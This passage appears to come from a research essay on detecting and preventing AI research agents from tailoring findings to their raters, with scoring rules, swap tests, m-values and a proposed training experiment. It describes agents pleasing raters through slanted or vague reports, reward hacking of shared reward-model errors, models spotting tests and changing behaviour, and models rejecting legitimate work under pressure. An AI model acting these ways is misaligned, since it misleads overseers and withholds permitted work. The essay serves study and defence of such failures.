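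Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were trained volunteers working for a bonus, not professionals. Outside judges also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, which suggests they were not empty compromises. The majority did not simply get its way, since minority opinions made up 29% of the opinions on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

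But people who endorse a statement about the voting age are agreeing on what to say together. The system did not check facts, so if everyone in the group was misinformed, the statement could be wrong too. The system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a stronger model might find shortcuts to winning approval. The essay on AI mediation adds that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". That is less of a worry for a panel of two or three experts.

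Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a newer test on X itself. From November 2025 to January 2026, an AI system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources.

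A smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes reached "helpful" status (13% against 18%) and "not helpful" status (1% against 4%). Bland notes would produce this pattern, but the AI notes also usually appeared later and attracted fewer ratings, which pulls a note's score toward the middle too. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had scored every note on a post, neither difference was statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the notes were bland or show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the ratings.

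### Making the agent commit

A developer can discourage vague reports by requiring each one to include a probability for the outcome of a later test. For the probe, this might be the probability that it reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on scenarios the agent has never seen. The developer then runs the test and subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the probe succeeds and 0 if it fails.

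If the evidence supports a probability of θ, the expected squared error is

θ(1 − θ) + (p − θ)²

The first part is the same whatever the agent writes, so the agent does best by stating θ. Suppose that θ is 30%:

| Report | Stated probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30% | 0.21 |
| Non-committal | 50% | 0.25 |
| A-leaning | 80% | 0.46 |
| B-leaning | 5% | 0.27 |

The non-committal report's error is only 0.04 higher than the balanced report's, while its rating is half a point higher. To cancel that lead, the developer would have to multiply the error by more than 12.5. At that weight, the balanced report's score would vary by chance from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

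Asking ten questions, each with a tenth of the weight, gives the same average incentive, and if the outcomes are independent it reduces the variation due to luck to about 0.7 points. Questions on which the evidence is fairly clear also help. If θ is 10%, an agent that hedges at 50% loses four times as many points. The developer should write the questions, because an agent that chose its own could stick to predictions that are nearly certain.

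The prediction needs a score separate from the raters' marks. A School A rater who sees "30%" may mark down the whole report. It would be better to show raters the question, the methods and the reasons for choosing them before any result. Otherwise their opinion of the methods may depend on the result, as it did for Mahoney's referees.

Predictions work only for questions that somebody can test, and School B's main doubt is about models that don't exist yet. A developer can approximate that test by holding back a stronger model, letting the agent study weaker ones, and scoring its prediction for the stronger one. A member of School B could reasonably reply that future models may differ from all of these. The report can still include a confidence level for questions about future models and describe the result that would change it, so that readers know what is being claimed even if nobody can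 score it yet.

### Mistakes that every school shares

Raters from different schools will miss an error that none of them recognizes. Suppose both schools accept the labels on the role-playing scenarios, but many of the answers labelled "deceptive" are ordinary acting. Every report that relies on those labels will then be wrong, and raters from School A and School B won't object.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw this happen with combined reward models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random starting points, turned each into a reward model, and averaged the five scores. When they used the average to pick the best of several summaries, the pick beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But in other tests, all five models shared some errors, and training exploited them. About half of a chatbot's answers became lists,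 though only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists. When a model was trained to write better summaries, its summaries doubled in length.

Combining scores protects against errors only when raters make different ones, and training can lead to unfamiliar kinds of reports that all the reward models misjudge in the same direction. Taking the lowest score did not solve this, and overall it did worse than the other ways of combining scores that Eisenstein and colleagues tried. However, their five reward models all learned from the same ratings, so raters from different schools should differ more.

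Later work has kept the main conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious rules greatly reduced exploitation in experiments, particularly when ratings were noisy, but that some failures remain because every ensemble member shares them.

Two papers from 2026 measured how much independent evidence a panel of language-model judges provides. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

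k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent judges would almost never all fail together. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

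By this formula, the mix of schools can matter more than the number of raters. If School A raters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, three of them would be worth 1.5 independent raters. Two raters from different schools, with a correlation of 0.1, would be worth 1.8. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones among alignment researchers.

A panel from one school would also miss the mistakes that all the schools share, but when rival schools agree, readers may take their agreement as strong proof. Developers can invite a rater from a neighbouring field, such as a psychologist who studies lying, and plant known errors in some reports to see whether the panel finds them. Testing predictions by experiment also helps, provided the experiment doesn't depend on the same faulty labels.

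### Correct findings that favour one school

When one school is right, the lowest-score rule can let the other school block a strong finding. Suppose the evidence against the probe becomes much stronger, and raters from both schools give the B-leaning report one more point, so that it scores 9 from B and 4 from A. Its mean rises to 6.5, which beats the balanced report's 6 despite school A's dislike. But its lowest score is still only 4, so it loses under the lowest-score rule. An agent trained under that rule might also learn to avoid experiments whose results would upset anybody.

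This is a good reason to prefer the mean of the school averages unless slanting is severe. Raters could also have to justify very low marks. A rater who gives a 3 would have to name a specific error, and somebody from the other school or a neutral statistician would check it. If the checker finds no error, the mark would count for less. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for Community Notes, in which one AI system attacks a note, another defends it, and the human rater judges the exchange. That could help an expert notice that an unwelcome result is sound, though two persuasive systems could also mislead the rater.

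Scoring the reports' predictions addresses this most directly. If the B-leaning report gave the probe a 5% chance of success and the probe then fails, the report earns nearly full marks for that prediction, whatever School A's raters think of it.

### The cost of a panel

Cross-school rating needs more expert time. At the £150 per task paid in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, rating 400 reports once each costs £60,000, and having a rater from each of two schools score them costs £120,000. Judgements from very small panels are also unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the majority judgement of harmfulness flipped on 17 prompts when only the most consistent annotators were counted, and on 11 when only the least consistent were.

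However, a developer can send each report in a training sample to just one rater, chosen at random from the two schools. The developer then trains one reward model on School A's ratings and another on School B's, and both models score every later report automatically. This costs no more than ordinary rating and still allows the lowest-score rule. But each reward model learns from half as many ratings, so the agent may find more errors to exploit.

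Language models that imitate experts cost even less, but they imitate some people better than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose using the limited human ratings where they would improve the training data most, with extra weight for people whose preferences the data represents badly. For alignment research, that could mean asking more questions of whichever school the models imitate badly. In TIGER, reward models trained on language models' ratings poorly predicted the judgments of one of the two PhD researchers. A developer who relies on imitated raters for most reports should therefore keep full human panels for the reports on which the two reward models disagree most, and for any report that will inform a decision to release a system.

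## How to test an agent for tailoring

A developer who hides the rater or adds raters from a second school still has to test whether the agent tailors its reports. A tailored report can look sound by itself, so reading a few reports isn't enough. The developer can check directly with a swap test, running the same task with only the cue about the rater changed and comparing the reports.

### The swap test, step by step

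1. Fix the task, the data, the tools, the model version and the budget. Start every run in a fresh workspace, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs.
2. Write four versions of the task. For the deception probe, one says that the report will go to a researcher who studies model internals (School A). Another names a researcher who studies whether results carry over to stronger models (School B). A third says nothing about the reader, and a fourth gives an irrelevant fact, such as which office the reader works in.
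3. Run the agent many times on each version, in random order, and save the full logs.
4. Remove the cue from everything the judges will see, and shuffle the reports.
5. Have the judges score each feature in the table below separately.
6. Compare the School A and School B reports with each other, then with the two control versions.

| Feature | What to record | A sign of tailoring in the probe example |
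|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Each school's terms, and claims that go beyond the measurements | "Represents deception" for School A, "learned the style" for School B |
| Citations | Which papers the report cites from a fixed list of relevant ones | Failed replications appear only in reports for School B |
| Analyses tried | Every analysis in the log | More attempts to retrain the probe for School A |
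| Analysis reported | Where its result falls among those the agent could have reported | The best layer for School A, the hardest scenarios for School B |
| Verdict | Supported, not supported or inconclusive, with a probability | "Supported" more often for School A |

Vocabulary and verdict need separate scores because only a change in vocabulary can be harmless. Balani and Panda offer a useful method for the judging. They showed the correct interpretation of the data to the judge but not to the model that wrote the report.

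They also counted hedging words, which showed why a program can't do all the scoring. When the model had to criticise a real effect, the average number of hedging words rose from 4.6 to 9.6. With the underpowered data, the same instruction lowered the average from 6.8 to 5.4, although the judge found a shift in tone in every response.

Repeated runs of the version without a cue show how much reports vary when nothing has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs, depending on the agent and its settings. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up with different strategies.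 A single pair of reports that disagree is therefore very weak evidence of tailoring.

The irrelevant cue shows whether any extra sentence about the reader changes the report. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations made some of the models they tested more sycophantic. In *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave 18 model variants research dilemmas with multiple-choice answers, then added messages that applied pressure without adding facts. The average score fell from 75.1 out of 100 to about 67, whether the messages were anonymous system notices or appeals from a named senior colleague. Their benchmark, IntegrityBench, has no irrelevant message as a control, so some of that drop might have followed any added message.

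The developer should also write each cue in several ways. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often small models' answers collapsed under pressure, and compared a standard wording with 12 alternatives by two writers. On average, the collapse rate was 13 to 29 percentage points lower with the alternatives, depending on the model. For one model, the rates for individual wordings ranged from 22.2 points below the standard wording's rate to 8.3 points above it. Running ten wordings of each cue ten times each would give a fairer estimate of tailoring than running one wording 100 times, especially if members of both schools write the wordings before anyone sees a report.

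### How many runs it takes

Suppose 10% of reports support the probe without a cue and the developer wants to detect a rise to 25% with the School A cue. Two conventions set the size of the test. At the 5% level, it wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. With 80% power, it finds a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs n in each condition:

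n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. For rates of 0.10 and 0.25, p̄ is 0.175 and the formula gives (1.053 + 0.443)² / 0.0225, or about 99.5, so each condition needs 100 runs. With only 20 runs per condition, by the same formula, the test would detect the change about 23% of the time.

| Change in supportive verdicts | Runs needed per condition |
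|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 32 |
| 10% to 25% | 100 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 |
| 40% to 55% | 173 |

The second and last rows both show a 15-point change, but the last takes more runs because verdicts vary more by chance when the rate is near one half. With 30 responses per cell, Balani and Panda could reliably detect only changes about as large as the one in the first row.

Some runs will be unusable. Bertran and colleagues' auditor excluded 23% of runs under the neutral prompt. At that rate, a developer would need 130 runs per condition to keep 100, or 520 runs for four conditions. These would cost about $870 at the $1.68 per run in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and more if the runs retrain a probe. But the auditor excluded over half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation. If a rater cue also leads to more faulty work, excluding that work could hide part of the tailoring. The developer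 should therefore also compare exclusion rates across conditions, and analyse the verdicts with and without the excluded runs.

Testing all five features raises the chance of a false alarm. Holm's method, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) applies to model comparisons, corrects for this by requiring lower p-values. With five tests, the smallest must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on. Detecting the rise from 10% to 25% at the 0.01 level would take about 150 runs per condition. A developer can avoid the extra runs by naming the verdict as the main outcome before the test and treating the other four features as clues to how it changed.

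A hundred runs of the probe task show how the agent handles that task, but not whether it tailors its work in general. For a general claim, the developer needs many tasks and should treat the task as the unit of analysis. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) did this with 15 tasks and five attempts at each. Treating every attempt as independent would typically have made its margins of error too narrow by a factor of about 1.5. Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because differences in difficulty then affect all conditions equally.

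### The m-value

The swap test compares groups of reports. It is also useful to know whether the analysis in one particular report is typical or an extreme choice. Miao and colleagues designed the m-value ("multiverse value") for this purpose. An ordinary p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result might vary with new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result might vary with other acceptable analyses:

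m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution of T with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus one with no stated belief.
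2. Several agents work from each description and log every statistical model they fit, including those they would never have reported.
3. Other agents check each analysis, repair it where possible and discard it if a major error remains.
4. The estimated m-value is twice the share of the remaining analyses that are at least as extreme as the report, in the same direction.

On the question of immigration and support for welfare, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed. All the analyses together cost about $100. The middle 95% of Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so neither a strongly negative result nor a significantly positive one would be unusual from the same data.

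Suppose a developer collects 1,000 acceptable analyses of the probe on new scenarios, and most give an AUROC near 0.72. If only 20 reach 0.85, a report of 0.85 has an m-value of 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. A value below 0.05 puts the report among the most extreme 5% of the sampled analyses, counting both ends. An m-value of 0.04 does not mean that the report has a 4% chance of being right. It also does not mean that the agent tailored the report, because an agent that picked acceptable analyses at random would get a value below 0.05 one time in 20.

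Such a report can still pass review, since reviewers ask whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis. All 1,000 analyses in the example meet that standard, including the 20 at the top. A reviewer who sees only one of them can't tell how many others gave a lower number.

When Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Among the teams' statistically significant results, 40% did. Significant results tend to be extreme, but only 16.7% of the agents' significant results had an m-value that low. This suggests that the human teams reported selectively, though they may also have had good reasons for choices that agents seldom make.

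In a swap test, the 0.05 cutoff is less useful than the reported result's percentile in the distribution. Suppose the agent always reports a result at the 80th percentile to School A and one at the 20th to School B. Every report has an m-value of 0.4, far above the cutoff, even though the two schools get different answers. Comparing the average percentile for each school would reveal the difference.

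The m-value also depends on the agents that supply the comparison. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with a different model and coding agent, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of 0.05. But about 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. A new and better method could also look extreme because few agents think of it. For a dispute between schools, the developer should assign each school's views to an equal number of agents and complete the set before looking at any report under test.

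### The missing training experiment

A swap test on a finished agent can detect tailoring, but it can't show whether ratings caused it or which protection would have prevented it. That requires training several copies of one starting model under different conditions. The simplest design has four arms:

| | One school scores each report | Both schools score each report |
|---|---|---|
| **The task names a rater's school** | The named rater alone scores the report | The named rater and one from the other school score it |
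| **The task says nothing about raters** | One rater, drawn after submission, scores the report | One rater from each school scores it |

Every arm uses the same tasks and equal numbers of raters from the two schools. When raters from both schools score a report, the reward is the average of their scores. The school named in each task is chosen by coin toss, so it is unrelated to the right answer.

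The tasks need answers that the developer knows and the agent can't find. The developer could measure the probe's AUROC beforehand on scenarios that the agent never sees. Published results are risky to use, because some agents in Bertran and colleagues' early tests repeated a known finding without analysing the data. For one of their final datasets, the researchers used a recent trial and reversed its hypothesis.

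School A's preferred answer should be right in half of the tasks and School B's in the other half, because an unbalanced set can hide errors. Half of IntegrityBench's tasks involve misconduct, and the other half are similar but legitimate. Anonymous pressure lowered the average score on the misconduct tasks only from 74.8 to 73.5, but it lowered the score on the legitimate ones from 75.3 to 61.4, because models started rejecting acceptable work. Similarly, an agent that always doubts probes would look rigorous if every probe in the test were bad.

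After training, all four agents and the starting model take the same swap test, with cues for both schools. The table gives the predicted difference between School A and School B reports, except in the last two rows.

| Hypothesis | Named, one school | Named, both schools | Hidden, one school | Hidden, both schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings teach tailoring to a model that had none | Large gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
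| The starting model already tailors, and ratings affect it | Gap grows | Gap shrinks | Gap stays about the same | Gap stays about the same |
| The starting model already tailors, and ratings don't affect it | Starting gap | Starting gap | Starting gap | Starting gap |
| Raters reward sound work whatever it concludes | Approval and accuracy both rise | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise |
| Raters reward vagueness | Some vague verdicts | Many | Many | Many |

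In the invented probe example, leaning toward a school improves the score only in the first arm, where the task names the one school that will score the report. With β = 1, the agent in that arm would write A-leaning reports 88% of the time for School A and under 1% of the time for School B. If raters' preference for their own school were only as large as the difference between distant and close referees at *PLOS ONE*, the shares would be 38% and 18%. About 80 runs per cue would be enough to detect even that smaller gap.

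The prediction in the second row is that an agent trained without any information about its raters may react to a user's mention of their school just as the starting model would, because it never learned what to do with such information. If an agent instead sees a school's name during training while both schools score its work, it loses half a point whenever it leans toward the named school, so training discourages leaning. If the experiment confirmed this, developers would have a reason to show rater cues during training and rely on cross-school rating instead of hiding the cues.

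The two hidden arms have the same expected reward, so they should differ mainly in how noisy the training is. A developer who wants to test the lowest-score rule would need another arm.

Accuracy shows whether an agent is tailoring its reports or learning to do better research. An agent that always gives the named rater's preferred verdict is right in half of the tasks. If approval rises while accuracy stays near 50%, the agent has learned to please the raters. If both rise and the cue makes no difference, the agent has probably learned something about good research from the ratings. The known answers also reveal a fixed slant, which a swap test can't detect. An agent that leans toward School A regardless of the reader will be more accurate on the tasks where School A is right.

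Each arm needs several training runs, perhaps five, or 20 in all, because two runs with identical settings can produce different behaviour. More reports from a single agent would show only how that agent behaves. Raters who took no part in the training should judge the final reports, so that an agent can't score well just by exploiting errors in a reward model. They could also choose between reports from different arms without knowing which arm produced each one, much as TIGER's raters chose between ideas from models trained on different tastes.

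### How the test can mislead

An agent may realise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

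Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Cues about the grader may be an exception. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models, including GPT-5.5, saw a grader's preference in the prompt, took it for a trap and did the opposite. A blunt sentence about the rater's school could likewise make an agent suspect a test and avoid tailoring, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it doesn't tailor.

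The cue is safer where an agent would normally see it, such as in the signature or the wording of a request. The developer can then mix logs from the swap test with the agent's ordinary logs and ask another copy of the model to tell them apart. The ordinary logs should come from the same agent, because Li and colleagues found that judgements also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts. Højmark and colleagues' contrastive belief updates avoid a visible cue by training the belief into the model.

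A negative result can also mean that the agent couldn't predict which reports the school's raters would prefer. The developer can check this in a separate session by asking the agent which of several reports a School A rater would prefer. If it can't identify the right one, the negative result is little evidence of what the agent would do after a thousand ratings from that school's raters.

Simulated raters create the opposite problem. A language model told to play a School B sceptic may reject every favourable result, while real sceptics accept some. Training with simulated raters would then produce far more tailoring than training with real ones. Before training, the developer should have real members of both schools score a few hundred reports, and check that the simulated raters reproduce their average scores and the gap between the schools. Members of the same school often disagree,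 so the simulated raters should reproduce that too.

Finally, the judges may share the raters' views. A judge from School A may see an A-leaning verdict as correct and notice a slant only in reports written for School B. A judge from each school should therefore score every report, and the developer should publish each school's scores separately. A report's wording can also reveal which cue the agent saw, so the judges who score the verdict should receive only a list of the report's claims in neutral language, each with its stated confidence.

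Language-model judges avoid some of these loyalties but make other errors. Balani and Panda cite a study by Hwang and colleagues in which 14 such judges assessed the same content using positively and negatively phrased questions, and some gave inconsistent answers up to 66% of the time. The developer can ask each question both ways and have human judges assess any report that gets contradictory answers.
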